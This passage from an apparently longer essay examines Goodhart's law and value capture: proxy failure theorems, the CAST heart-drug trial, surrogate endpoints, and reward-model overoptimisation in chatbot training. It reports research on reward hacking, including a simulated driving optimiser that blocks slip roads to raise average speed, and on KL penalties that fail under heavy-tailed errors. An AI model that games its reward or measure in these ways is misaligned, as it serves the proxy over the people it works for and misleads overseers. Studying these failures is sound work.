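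Nguyen offers several reasons why people let a number replace the goal it was meant to measure. A clear score brings some of the pleasure of a game, in which players always know what to do and how well they are doing. It also makes decisions easy to justify to strangers. We can't observe abstract goals directly, so we invent proxies for them. The psychiatrist George Ainslie suggests in *Behavioral proxies compete by the time courses of their rewards* (2024) that a proxy may become a goal in its own right if it makes a good story.

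Nguyen also thinks that people trust numbers because they are easy to take in, and cites psychological research in which people were more likely to believe claims in more legible type. Some caution is sensible, because Klein and colleagues could not reproduce a related finding that hard-to-read type makes people reason more carefully.

### What value capture costs

Nguyen argues that value capture has a downside, starting from the claim that people do better with values that suit their own personality and circumstances. When he took up rock climbing, he tried to climb harder and harder routes, which is how most beginners measure progress, and it made him miserable. He then looked for elegant routes and climbed them as delicately as he could, and his trips left him happy and rested.

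Nguyen also assumes that people need experience to find out which values suit them, an idea taken from the philosopher Elijah Millgram. Millgram thinks we try out a goal, notice whether it leaves us engaged or bored, and adjust it. Groups can do the same. Improvising comedians, for example, have learned to accept every suggestion and build on it, which works well on stage but would not suit a philosophy seminar.

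Nguyen draws on the historian Theodore Porter's work on quantification to explain why institutional metrics are hard to adjust in this way. The English once measured land in hides. A hide was enough land to support an average family, so it was smaller in a fertile valley than on poor soil, and only people with local knowledge could say how big it should be. Distant officials could manage acres much more easily, although acreage is a poor guide to how well a family can live on the land. An institution that compares or adds up figures from many places needs everyone to count in the same way, so it can't let each person change the measure to suit themselves.

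By definition, someone who undergoes value capture adopts the metric without adjusting it. Nguyen therefore concludes that their values are likely to suit them less well, even if they chose the metric freely and knowingly.

They may still be better off with the metric than without it. Many people who buy step counters would otherwise hardly exercise, and a crude goal may do them more good than a subtle one they never act on. Nguyen accepts that value capture is not always wrong, and says it trades fit for efficiency. He thinks a precise, shared target can be worth the loss of fit when people are trying to cut carbon emissions or raise vaccination rates, but finds it much harder to see the benefit of everyone having the same values in music or fitness.

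People would face the same problem if they wrote their own metrics. In a slightly fictionalised example, Nguyen and his colleagues in the humanities agree on targets to present to their university's administration, including a 5 per cent increase in the number of posts. He would also like to push for creative work, but they have no way to track creativity over the years as their representatives change. Nguyen calls it *value swamping* when shared targets like these come to dominate the values of the people who helped to write them. Even when people write the targets themselves, a large group can adopt only those that all its members can understand and apply.

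### Neth's reply

Neth agrees that something goes wrong in value capture, but thinks Nguyen's account leaves it unclear what the problem is. Proxies distort our values by definition but can still be worth using, so distortion alone can't show that a proxy is bad overall. To show that, we need to know when pursuing the proxy leads to worse outcomes, judged by the true value.

Neth argues that under plausible conditions it eventually does, and he presents this as vindicating the idea that there is something bad about value capture.

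Nguyen and Neth disagree less than it seems, because Nguyen set out to describe the harms of value capture, not to prove that they always outweigh the benefits. Neth is right that the harms alone don't show whether value capture is bad overall. But his model leaves out the danger that value capture can change what people value. In the model, the true value stays the same while people maximise the proxy, so there is always a standard by which they have done badly.

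One remedy Neth considers is to stop when things seem to be getting worse, which requires only a general sense of how things are going. He warns that this is often hard to judge, because the harm may be delayed or have some other cause. Value capture makes it harder, because people may rely on the metric to tell how things are going. The couple with the step counters, for example, could have judged their holiday a great success by their step counts.

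### Does the user have to know what is missing?

A passenger who understands the Underground diagram knows what it leaves out and why, so she knows not to judge distances by it. People who have come to treat a measure as the thing itself have lost this kind of knowledge or no longer act on it. It is less clear whether an abstraction needs a user with this knowledge to be faithful, or whether the knowledge only helps keep it faithful.

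One reason to think users must know a description's limits is that what they know affects how they use it, and so whether it misleads them. The United Nations' Human Development Index ranks countries by how well they support quality of life. According to the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, whose account Nguyen reports, the committee behind it published a long report alongside the ranking and made clear that the ranking was a gross oversimplification. Governments largely ignored the report and became very keen to improve their rank, even though no concrete reward depended on it. The committee's knowledge of what it had left out was little help once other people started using the ranking as a target. If we assess a description together with its users, as Parker does with models, the users' ignorance of its limits is a defect in the combination.

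But a description can give the right answers to someone who doesn't know what it omits. A child can follow the diagram to Cockfosters without knowing that it isn't to scale. People used thermometers successfully long before anyone understood how temperature relates to the motion of molecules, so they could not have said which details a temperature reading leaves out. If faithfulness required that knowledge, a map could stop being faithful because its owner forgot how the designer had drawn it, even if the railway and the owner's journeys stayed the same.

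People can know what a measure leaves out and still treat it as the thing itself. An academic may lecture on the faults of citation counts, for example, yet use them to decide what to write.

Under the definition of faithfulness, users' awareness of what a description leaves out matters only because it affects how they will use the description. This supports the view that awareness is helpful but not essential, since other safeguards can have the same effect. For example, passengers can't misread distances on a route planner that lists only the lines to take and the stations where they should change. But the planner's designers had to know which misuse to prevent, and nobody could have foreseen that the laboratory's grouped DNA data would later mislead a researcher tracking a single strain. When a description's makers can't foresee how people will use it, a user who knows what it leaves out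 may be the only safeguard.

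## Why a proxy fails when it is optimised

Knowing that a proxy leaves something out doesn't tell us how much harm will come from maximising it. Every measure is at least slightly wrong, but if a proxy is close to the true value everywhere, people can't lose much by maximising it, however hard they optimise.

Write u(s) for the true value of a state s and û(s) for the proxy's value, and suppose the two never differ by more than ε. Let s* be the state with the highest true value and ŝ the state with the highest proxy value. Then

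u(ŝ) ≥ û(ŝ) − ε ≥ û(s*) − ε ≥ u(s*) − 2ε.

The first and last steps hold because the proxy is always within ε of the true value. The middle step holds because no state has a higher proxy value than ŝ. So maximising the proxy gives a state whose true value is at most 2ε below the best possible. If a school scores job applicants and every score is within 3 points of the applicant's real merit, the applicant with the top score is at most 6 points worse than the best one, however many people apply.

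The bound assumes that the proxy and the true value are measured on the same scale, and step counts and health are not. But rescaling a proxy doesn't change which option scores highest, as long as higher values stay higher, so the bound still applies if some rescaled version of the proxy stays within ε of the true value.

More precisely, the same argument shows that the loss is at most the amount by which the proxy understates the value of the best state plus the amount by which it overstates the value of the chosen one. Accuracy on average therefore gives little protection, because a search for high proxy values favours states that the proxy overstates. A proxy could be nearly perfect for 999,999 states in a million and still lead a thorough search to the one state whose value it greatly overstates.

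Optimising a proxy does serious harm only if it leads to a state where the proxy and the goal differ greatly. People usually check a proxy against ordinary cases, such as schools that teach in the normal way. Optimising it then pushes the world towards cases nobody has checked, where the proxy and the goal may no longer agree.

### Four routes to a large gap

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimisation can break the link between a proxy and a goal.

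- *Regressional*: The proxy equals the true value plus noise, so choosing the highest readings also means choosing the luckiest errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a team that drafts basketball players on height alone.
- *Extremal*: Optimisation leads to extreme states, where the usual relationship breaks down. A wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than its makers designed it for, so its highest readings are a poor guide to the damage.
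- *Causal*: Someone's action changes what connects the proxy to the goal. A company that uses measured wind speeds to plan its windmills may build so many that they slow the wind.
- *Adversarial*: Other people exploit the proxy for their own ends. In a story about colonial India that may not be true, the British offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

The regressional and extremal routes require only selection. A university that admits the applicants with the highest test scores has no effect on those scores, but it may still admit some people who were merely lucky. The causal route requires an intervention, as in the earlier examples of cholesterol and inflation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a hypothetical case from AI in which long answers tend to be better only because informative answers are long. Training a chatbot on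 a measure that favours length would then make its answers longer without improving them.

Manheim and Garrabrant point out that causal failure doesn't require ignorance. The windmill company may understand the wind perfectly and still make its old measurements useless by building. They also note that these kinds of failure often occur together. The cobra breeders raised the number of dead snakes through a cause that officials had not considered, so their scheme was causal as well as adversarial.

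*Embedded Agency* likens the regressional route to interpolation and the extremal route to extrapolation. Extremal errors are harder to anticipate because they occur outside the range of past experience, whereas regressional errors occur within it, where we can study them.

### When the error is noise

Suppose we are choosing among candidates whose true values follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A test measures each candidate's true value but adds independent noise with the same distribution. Since value and noise have the same distribution, each accounts for half of the reading on average. If a candidate's reading is 3, their expected true value is therefore 1.5.

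Anyone who took the reading at face value will be disappointed, but choosing this candidate was not a mistake, because a true value of 1.5 is better than about 93 per cent of candidates. With this kind of noise, a higher reading always implies a higher expected value. A reading of 6, for example, would have implied an expected value of 3.

*Embedded Agency* calls regressional failure the easiest kind to beat, because we can use Bayes' rule to discount the readings. Halving every reading leaves the ranking unchanged if everyone took the same test, but discounting can change it when some tests are more reliable than others. If the noise in a better test has a standard deviation of only 0.5, a candidate who gets 2 on it has an expected value of 1.6. That candidate is a better choice than the one who got 3 on the noisier test, whose expected value is 1.5.

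Noise can do more damage if extreme errors are not rare enough. Suppose one reading in 1,000 also contains a blunder that adds an error between −100 and 100, with every size equally likely. The table gives the approximate expected true value of the candidate with the highest reading.

| Candidates tested | Normal noise only | With rare blunders |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
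| 1,000 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | Less than 0.1 |

With normal noise, a wider search always finds a better candidate. With blunders, a wider search helps at first, but a search of 10,000 candidates does hardly better than picking someone at random. About ten of those candidates will be measured with a blunder, and the winner is nearly always someone whose score was raised by a large one. A reading of 8 is about 160 times as likely to come from a blunder as from an excellent candidate with ordinary luck.

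These blunders have a maximum size, so a wider search would eventually start to find good candidates again. Truly *heavy-tailed* noise has no maximum, and large errors become rarer only slowly with size. If the true values have a much thinner tail, as in a normal distribution, an extreme reading almost certainly comes from an extreme error. The reading then gives almost no information about the candidate, and the benefit of selecting on the measure disappears. Thomas (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, concludes that how hard we should optimise a flawed measure depends heavily on the distribution of its errors.

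El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, consider an intermediate case. The goal is equally likely to have any value between 0 and 1, and each reading is the goal plus exponentially distributed noise, which is never negative. If the noise averages 0.1, picking from the top 10 per cent of readings gives an expected goal of 0.90, and being more selective doesn't improve it. Any reading above 1 must include some noise, and with exponential noise, the odds that an option is good rather than poor are the same at a reading of 5 as at a reading of 1.

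El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this *weak* Goodhart, because further optimisation is useless but harmless. In *strong* Goodhart, the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the top readings, so further optimisation reduces the goal. They prove that this can happen when the noise has a heavier tail than the goal. For heavy-tailed noise, they suggest as a rule of thumb that if the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.9, we shouldn't be more selective than roughly the top half. To pick safely from the top 1 per cent, we would need a correlation of 0.99995.

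This rule would be far too cautious for normally distributed noise. Among the top readings, the correlation with the goal still shrinks towards zero as we become more selective, but the expected value of the goal keeps rising. The low correlation means only that the differences between the top readings are mostly luck. The overall correlation is therefore not enough to decide how selective to be, and data from ordinary cases may contain too few extreme errors for us to estimate how common they are.

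If the noise is independent of the true value, choosing among the candidates whose readings are above any given bar is no worse, on average, than choosing at random from everyone. Better and worse candidates have the same chances of every error, so a better candidate is always at least as likely to get a reading above the bar.

That protection disappears if the errors vary more for bad options than for good ones. Suppose half of all fund managers are careful and beat the market by 1 per cent a year on average, while the other half are gamblers and trail it by 1 per cent. Luck has a standard deviation of 1 percentage point for the careful managers and 3 for the gamblers. A manager who beats the market by 2 per cent this year is probably careful, with odds of 3 to 1. One who beats it by 6 per cent is almost certainly a gambler, so an investor who picks the manager with the best recent results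 will do worse than one who picks at random.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an extreme version in which optimising the measure eventually makes the expected goal infinitely bad. In their example, the errors average zero and have the same variance for every value of the goal, and only the thickness of the tail differs. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) treats the problem formally without assuming independence.

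Heavy-tailed errors can also make a common safeguard in AI fail. Developers often train a language model to produce answers that score well on a learned measure of what people prefer. Because that measure has errors, they penalise the model for moving too far from its original behaviour, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the penalty works well if the errors are light-tailed, but that if they are heavy-tailed, some models can score arbitrarily high while being no more useful than the original.

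This can happen because the penalty for changing very rare behaviour is small. Suppose the original model gives a certain kind of answer once in a billion times, and the measure overrates such answers by a million points. A new model that gives them once in a thousand times, and otherwise behaves as before, scores about 1,000 points higher on average. Its divergence from the original is only about 0.02 bits, and 999 in 1,000 of its answers are no better than before.

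### When the proxy leaves something out

*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* assumes independent noise in order to study the regressional route. Its discussion section contrasts this with a more familiar danger, in which pursuing one goal uses up resources that another goal needs. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) modelled that danger in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*.

They describe the world by a list of features, all of which people value. True value rises with every feature, but so does a cost, which can't exceed a fixed limit. Each feature also has a lower bound. The proxy rises with the features it includes and omits at least one other. An optimiser, in their story a robot, changes the world until the proxy is as high as it can be.

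They prove that if this process settles on a final state, every feature the proxy omits will be at its minimum. Suppose the proxy includes happiness but not beauty, and beauty is still above its minimum in the final state. The optimiser could then reduce beauty slightly, which would free resources without affecting the proxy, and use them to increase happiness. That would raise the proxy, so the state could not have been final.

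We can follow this process in Neth's earlier example, where the true value is happiness x plus beauty y, the proxy is x, and the resource limit is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The table shows one possible path from x = y = 3, in which the optimiser uses up the spare resources before it reduces beauty.

| Happiness (the proxy) | Beauty | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
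| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

True value rises at first because the starting state uses only 16 units of the available resources, so happiness can increase without any loss of beauty. After that, each further gain in happiness requires a larger loss of beauty than the last. When x is 4 and y is 2, a tiny increase in happiness requires about four times as large a decrease in beauty. By the end, the ratio is 19 to 1, but the optimiser still increases happiness because the proxy doesn't include beauty.

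Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website that recommends content. Its designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose none can fall below zero, and the site starts with 3 each of revenue and engagement and 6.4 each of diversity and well-being, for a total of 18.8. If the designers maximise only revenue plus engagement, the total can rise to 20 along the way, but it ends at 14.1, with diversity and well-being at zero.

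The theorem assumes that every feature competes for the same resources. A school that maximises test scores might protect its pupils' sleep even though sleep isn't in the proxy, because tired pupils do badly in tests. The argument about trading one feature for another would then fail. To predict whether optimisation will damage something the proxy omits, we need to know whether damaging it would raise the proxy.

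Neth points out that the theorem also covers correlated proxies, because its proof assumes only that the proxy rises with the features it includes. Suppose a department values the quality of its papers but maximises citations, and both take staff time. Quality is then a feature the proxy omits, and in the long run the department will reduce it to the minimum. Good papers may have attracted more citations in the past, but this correlation can disappear once people find ways to get citations with less effort.

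### How bad it can get

Reducing an unmentioned feature to its minimum may do little harm if the minimum is tolerable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives the condition under which optimisation can become arbitrarily harmful. The condition, which Neth calls *Compactness*, is that for any level of true value, the feasible states that reach at least that level form a compact set when we ignore the features' lower bounds. Roughly, this means that if we keep changing the world in any one direction, it eventually becomes either infeasible or worse than that level.

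If Compactness holds, then for any level of true value, however low, optimising the proxy will eventually push true value to that level or below, provided the lower bound of an unmentioned feature is low enough. Compactness implies that the proxy has a maximum among the feasible states that are at least as good as the chosen level. Starting from the state where the proxy reaches that maximum, the optimiser can still reduce an unmentioned feature and use the freed resources to raise the proxy further. Any feasible state with a proxy value above that maximum must be worse than the chosen level.

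Neth's example satisfies Compactness. If we remove the lower bound on beauty, happiness can rise only from 4.25 to just under 4.33, because 2ˣ must stay below 20. Yet the optimiser will keep reducing beauty for ever, because each reduction still allows a small gain in happiness. When beauty reaches −10, the total is about −5.7.

Neth has two objections to using Compactness to explain proxy failure. The first is that Compactness is too weak, because the theorem establishes only what would happen if the lower bounds were low enough. In the example with a lower bound of zero, Compactness holds wherever we start, but someone who starts with 2 of each feature is better off after maximising the proxy.

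His second objection is that Compactness is also too strong, because it can't hold if there is a limit to how bad things can get. If no state is worse than some minimum value, the set of feasible states at least that good includes every feasible state. This set isn't compact, because features have no lower bounds and we can keep reducing them without leaving the set. But proxies can surely fail even if there is a worst possible outcome. Neth rescales the true value in his example to lie between 0 and 1 without changing how it ranks the states. Compactness then no longer holds, but the best state and the proxy's maximum don't change, and maximising the proxy still makes things worse for someone who starts with 3 of each.

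### Minimal Balance and Actual Balance

Neth replaces Compactness with two conditions that account for the real lower bounds. *Minimal Balance* holds if, in every feasible state with the highest true value, at least one unmentioned feature is above its minimum. Maximising the proxy reduces every unmentioned feature to its minimum, so under this condition the result can't be the best state.

The condition holds in the example because the best state has about 3.32 units of beauty. It would fail if the true value were x + 2y, the limit were x + y ≤ 5 and the proxy were y. A unit of y would then add twice as much value as a unit of x and use the same amount of the limit, so the best state would have x = 0 and y = 5. Maximising the proxy would lead to that state, even though the proxy leaves out x, which also has value.

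Missing the best state may not matter much if things still improve. But under a condition called *Actual Balance*, maximising the proxy will eventually make things worse than if nobody had done anything. The condition holds if some feature the proxy omits starts above its minimum, and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the starting state.

In the example, the best feasible state without beauty has a total of 4.25. Actual Balance therefore holds for someone who starts with 3 of each feature, but not for someone who starts with 2 of each. If happiness and beauty start out equal, it holds when each is above about 2.12.

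Neth's conditions also require less precise measurements of true value. Compactness can fail when we change the scale, even if the ranking of states stays the same. Actual Balance depends only on the ranking, and Minimal Balance only on which states are best. To apply Actual Balance to a school, we wouldn't need to put a number on education, only to judge whether a school that, say, had stopped teaching anything outside the test would be worse than the present one, however high its scores.

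The Actual Balance condition comes close to assuming the theorem's conclusion. It assumes that losing a feature the proxy omits would leave us worse off than now, and the theorem adds only that optimisation will eventually cause that loss. The condition is useful mainly because it gives us a specific question to ask about each missing feature, which is whether losing it would leave us worse off than now. Neth thinks it often would, because the present state of the world is at least somewhat well rounded and there may be reasons for the way things are. This seems plausible for a university department that already produces some significant research, but less plausible for a failing institution, which may have little to lose.

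The answer also depends on how low the unmentioned features can go. If a rule in the example kept beauty at 2 or above, maximising the proxy would give 4 of happiness and 2 of beauty. People who started with 3 of each would still have a total of 6. A minimum standard for an unmentioned feature can therefore limit the damage, but somebody has to know about that feature and be able to enforce the standard.

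### What the theorems leave open

The results concern where optimisation ends, and Neth stresses that they can't be used to predict how soon the harm will appear. In the table, true value doesn't fall below its starting level until happiness rises above 4, so someone who stopped before then would have benefited from the proxy. How long it takes to reach that point depends on how the optimiser works, which is left open in the model by design. True value could also fall from the start if the optimiser reduced beauty before using up its spare resources.

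*Dynamic diversity is the answer to proxy failure* (Kurth-Nelson, Sullivan and colleagues, 2024) cites an essay by Jascha Sohl-Dickstein for the claim that optimising a proxy too efficiently is "reliably" harmful. The theorems support this for proxies that satisfy Actual Balance, but not for every proxy. A wider search is never harmful when the noise is normally distributed, and people who start from a poor enough state can gain even from maximising a crude measure.

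The model also leaves out uncertainty. Neth suggests treating each feature as an average over what might happen. His results still hold, but true value then can't depend on how the features vary together. A hospital with two generators needs to know how likely they are to fail at the same time, which can't be worked out from the average reliability of each.

Both theorems are about proxies that omit a feature, but a proxy can also fail by rewarding the wrong thing. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) studies rewards that give some credit for reaching a stepping stone as well as for reaching the goal. Suppose reaching the goal is worth 100 points, but the agent then needs about 1,000 steps to get into position to reach it again. Pursuing the goal earns about 0.1 points a step. If the designers also give 5 points for every step spent at the stepping stone, the agent earns 50 times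 as much by staying there, so it never reaches the goal. The extra reward is small compared with 100, but the agent collects it at every step, so the error is large in terms of the 2ε bound.

Finally, the model has only one optimiser, which causes every change. In real life, other events may stop it from reducing an unmentioned feature to the minimum, though Neth thinks it would be unwise to rely on this. Other people may also respond to the proxy, as the cobra breeders did. They had no interest in controlling snakes, and they changed what the authorities could infer from a dead cobra. The model leaves out such people, who could make a proxy fail long before the optimiser had used up its resources.

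## Proxies optimised in practice: heart drugs, reward models and AI tests

The theorems on proxy failure assume the true value is known. To tell whether a real proxy has failed, researchers have to measure the true value, or something closer to it, alongside the proxy. Medicine provides some of the clearest evidence because researchers can count deaths.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

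After a heart attack, many people have premature heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991) describes these beats as a risk factor for death that doctors often treated with drugs. The beats predicted death independently of how well the heart's main pumping chamber was working, which made it more plausible that they were a cause. Doctors could use a portable monitor to check whether a drug suppressed the beats, but they needed a large trial to find out whether it saved lives.

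The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) enrolled people who had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six premature beats an hour. The investigators first tried the drugs encainide, flecainide and moricizine. They then randomised only the patients whose premature beats one of the drugs had suppressed, about three-quarters of those recruited by March 1989. Everyone in the comparison, including the placebo group, had therefore already responded to a drug as measured by the proxy.

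The investigators stopped giving encainide and flecainide early because too many patients were dying. The table shows the deaths among the 1,498 patients in that part of the trial, over an average of ten months.

| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular heartbeat | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Other causes | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 26 |

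About 8.3 per cent of patients on the drugs died, compared with 3.5 per cent on placebo. Most of the extra deaths came from irregular heartbeats, which the drugs were supposed to prevent. Fainting and other non-fatal problems were about equally common in the two groups, so patients' symptoms would have given doctors little warning. A doctor treating a few dozen of these patients could easily have blamed the deaths on the patients' heart attacks.

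Because the trial was randomised, it is strong evidence that these two drugs increased deaths among patients like these. It doesn't show that suppressing premature beats is itself harmful, since the drugs also affected the heart in other ways. Echt and colleagues could not explain the extra deaths. The trial continued with moricizine, and the investigators changed the entry rules to find patients at greater risk of serious irregular heartbeats (*The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, 1992). They also stopped this phase early.

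A recent review, *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, accepts that CAST justified a prominent warning against giving flecainide to people with a previous heart attack and a weakened heart. But it argues that doctors then applied the trial's result to many other heart conditions without direct evidence.

### The surrogate paradox

In medical research, a *surrogate* is a measure that stands in for the outcome patients care about. An invented example shows how a drug can improve a good surrogate and still increase deaths. Suppose that 30 per cent of untreated patients have frequent premature beats, and that 10 per cent of this group die, compared with 3 per cent of the others. A drug cuts the share with frequent beats to 10 per cent, but a side effect adds 4 percentage points to everyone's risk of death.

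| Premature beats | Share of patients, placebo | Mortality, placebo | Share of patients, drug | Mortality, drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 30% | 10% | 10% | 14% |
| Infrequent | 70% | 3% | 90% | 7% |
| All patients | 100% | 5.1% | 100% | 7.7% |

If the drug had only suppressed abnormal beats, mortality would have fallen from 5.1 to 3.7 per cent. Its side effect instead raised mortality to 7.7 per cent. Yet frequent abnormal beats were still associated with higher mortality among patients taking the drug, so a researcher who rechecked that correlation after treatment would have found nothing wrong.

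Statisticians call this the *surrogate paradox*. The surrogate is correlated with better outcomes and the treatment improves the surrogate, but the treatment still makes outcomes worse. This can happen even if the correlation holds and the side effect is smaller than this one. If premature beats were merely a sign of damaged heart muscle, suppressing them would save nobody, and any harm from side effects would have no benefit to offset it. In the example, mortality would then rise to 9.1 per cent.

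The paradox can also happen without any side effect, if the treatment improves the surrogate mainly in people harmed by that improvement. Suppose suppressing premature beats lowers the risk of death by 2 percentage points for 80 per cent of patients and raises it by 3 points for the rest. Suppressing them in everyone would lower the average risk by 1 point, but a drug that suppresses them only in the second group would raise it by 0.6 points.

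In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a criterion for a safe surrogate. The treatment must affect the surrogate, the surrogate must help to predict the outcome, and

P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate).

The surrogate must capture the treatment's whole effect on the outcome, so that once we know the surrogate's value for a patient, learning which treatment they received adds no information about their outcome. This has the same form as the definition of a sufficient summary, with the treatment as the detail that no longer matters.

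The invented drug fails the test because, among patients with frequent premature beats, 14 per cent die on the drug and 10 per cent die on placebo. If the criterion held, the two mortality columns would be identical, and moving patients from the first row to the second could only reduce deaths. With more than two categories, it also matters how the treatment changes the surrogate. A drug could reduce the average number of premature beats by helping mild cases while pushing a few patients to dangerous levels.

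Prentice's criterion is hard to use because researchers can check it only in a trial that measures both the surrogate and the outcome. By then they know whether that drug works, and they still have to assume that the next drug won't have a new side effect. The check can also mislead them, because randomisation makes the two groups alike only as a whole. Patients who still have frequent abnormal beats on the drug may be sicker than patients who have them on placebo. If so, their higher mortality wouldn't prove that the drug had harmed them.

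Regulators still use surrogates, since waiting to count deaths can delay a useful drug for years. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considers some, such as lower blood pressure and lower LDL cholesterol, well enough established for ordinary approval. For serious conditions, it can also grant *accelerated approval* if a drug improves a surrogate that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. The company must then run trials to confirm the benefit. In 2008 the FDA granted accelerated approval to bevacizumab for advanced breast cancer because it delayed tumour growth. Later trials found a smaller delay and no improvement in survival, and the agency withdrew its approval for that use in 2011.

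Since 2022 the FDA has been able to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval. Its published list of surrogates specifies the disease, the patients and how the drug works for each one, because a surrogate that is reliable for one kind of drug may not be for another.

### Learned reward models

AI developers who want a chatbot to give helpful answers can't ask people to judge every answer it produces during training, so they ask people to compare a limited number of pairs of answers and train a second model to predict which answer people will prefer. This *reward model* scores each answer, and the developers optimise the chatbot to produce answers that score well. The score is a proxy for how people would have judged the answer, and their judgement is a proxy for whether the answer helps them.

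In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured how this proxy behaves as optimisation continues. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they replaced people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the "gold" model. They used it to choose the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on most of these choices. Finally, they optimised answers for a smaller model's score and checked how the gold score changed.

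One method was *best-of-n* sampling, in which the chatbot writes n answers and the small model selects the one it scores highest. Another was reinforcement learning, which changes the chatbot itself. With both methods, the score from the small model kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

For best-of-n, the improvement in the gold score closely followed the formula

gain = d(α − βd),

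where d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the selected answers and the chatbot's usual ones. The constant α describes how quickly the gold score improves at first, and β how quickly the losses build up. The gain peaks at d = α/2β and is back to zero at twice that distance. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, for example, the gain would peak at 1.25, after choosing from about 1,400 answers.

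The researchers chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000. When they extended the experiment to 60,000 answers, the formula predicted the new results well, which makes it less likely that it only fit the original data.

Larger reward models did better. As their size increased, β fell smoothly, so the gold score peaked higher and later. More training data also helped, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly did better than chance. The size of the chatbot had surprisingly little effect on when the gold score peaked. A chatbot with 6 billion parameters improved less than one with 1.2 billion, because it started from a better position, but its gold score peaked after almost the same amount of optimisation. This result is weaker because it comes from only two chatbot sizes.

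Independent, normally distributed noise cannot explain the fall, because it never makes a wider search harmful. Gao and his colleagues think the cause was mainly extremal, meaning that optimisation led to answers unlike those they had trained the small models on. These answers might be much longer, for example.

One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" When n was 10, a small reward model selected "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. When n was 100, it selected an answer about a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. When n was 30,000, it selected an answer about potholes, which had a gold score of 0.55, slightly higher than the sponge's.

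The example shows that individual questions don't follow the smooth average curve. It also shows a limitation of the whole experiment, because most people would prefer the sponge. The gold model was only a better-trained proxy. Optimisation could raise its score and still make answers worse for people, and the experiment would not detect this. Gao and his colleagues say this mismatch between the labels and what people want is their study's main limitation.

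Later research found similar behaviour in *direct alignment*, which trains a chatbot on people's preferences without building a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods when quality is measured by how often GPT-4 preferred the chatbot's answers to human ones. Correcting for length did not remove the problem and may have made it worse, so length was not the only feature the training exploited.

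*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proves that under certain conditions, which best-of-n meets, the true value changes direction at most once as optimisation increases. It may therefore rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

Suppose a proxy ranks 99 per cent of a chatbot's answers in the correct order, with true values rising steadily from 0 for the worst to almost 1 for the best. The remaining 1 per cent are worthless, but the proxy ranks them top. On average, an answer chosen at random is worth 0.49, the answer with the highest proxy score out of 10 is worth 0.81, the highest out of 100 only 0.36, and the highest out of 1,000 almost nothing. Khalaf and colleagues offer a method for finding how far to optimise the proxy, but it needs some true scores.

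### Keeping close to familiar behaviour

If a proxy is reliable in ordinary conditions, one precaution is to stay near those conditions while optimising it. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) define both proxies and reward hacking relative to a *base policy*, which is some familiar way of behaving, such as how people normally drive. A measure is a proxy if it correlates with the true value under the base policy. *Reward hacking* occurs if optimising the proxy leads to a lower true value than the base policy does.

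In one of their simulations, a few self-driving cars share a motorway with human drivers, and the goal is to shorten journeys. Average speed seems a reasonable proxy because, when people drive normally, journeys are shorter when it is higher. But a computer optimising average speed learned to block the slip roads with the self-driving cars. Traffic on the motorway then moved freely, while the drivers stuck on the slip roads never got on.

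Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a limit on the damage. Let r be the correlation between the proxy and the true value under the base policy. If both are in units of their standard deviations,

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r.

Here χ² (chi-squared) measures how far behaviour has moved from the base policy. To calculate it, we find how many times as common each kind of behaviour has become, average this over the new behaviour and subtract 1. Suppose the proxy has improved by 2 and χ² is 9. If r is 0.9, the true value must have improved by at least 0.77. If r is 0.5, the lower limit on the change is about −1.2, so the true value may have fallen.

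This measure responds strongly when rare behaviour becomes much more common. In the earlier example, a chatbot starts giving a very rare kind of answer a million times more often. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is tiny, but χ² is about 1,000, so a penalty based on χ² would discourage the change much more.

The table gives the true value in four of their experiments, where higher is better. It compares the base policy, the result of optimising the proxy alone, and the best result from adding a penalty for moving away from the base policy.

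| Task | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with best penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 |
| Insulin doses (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 |
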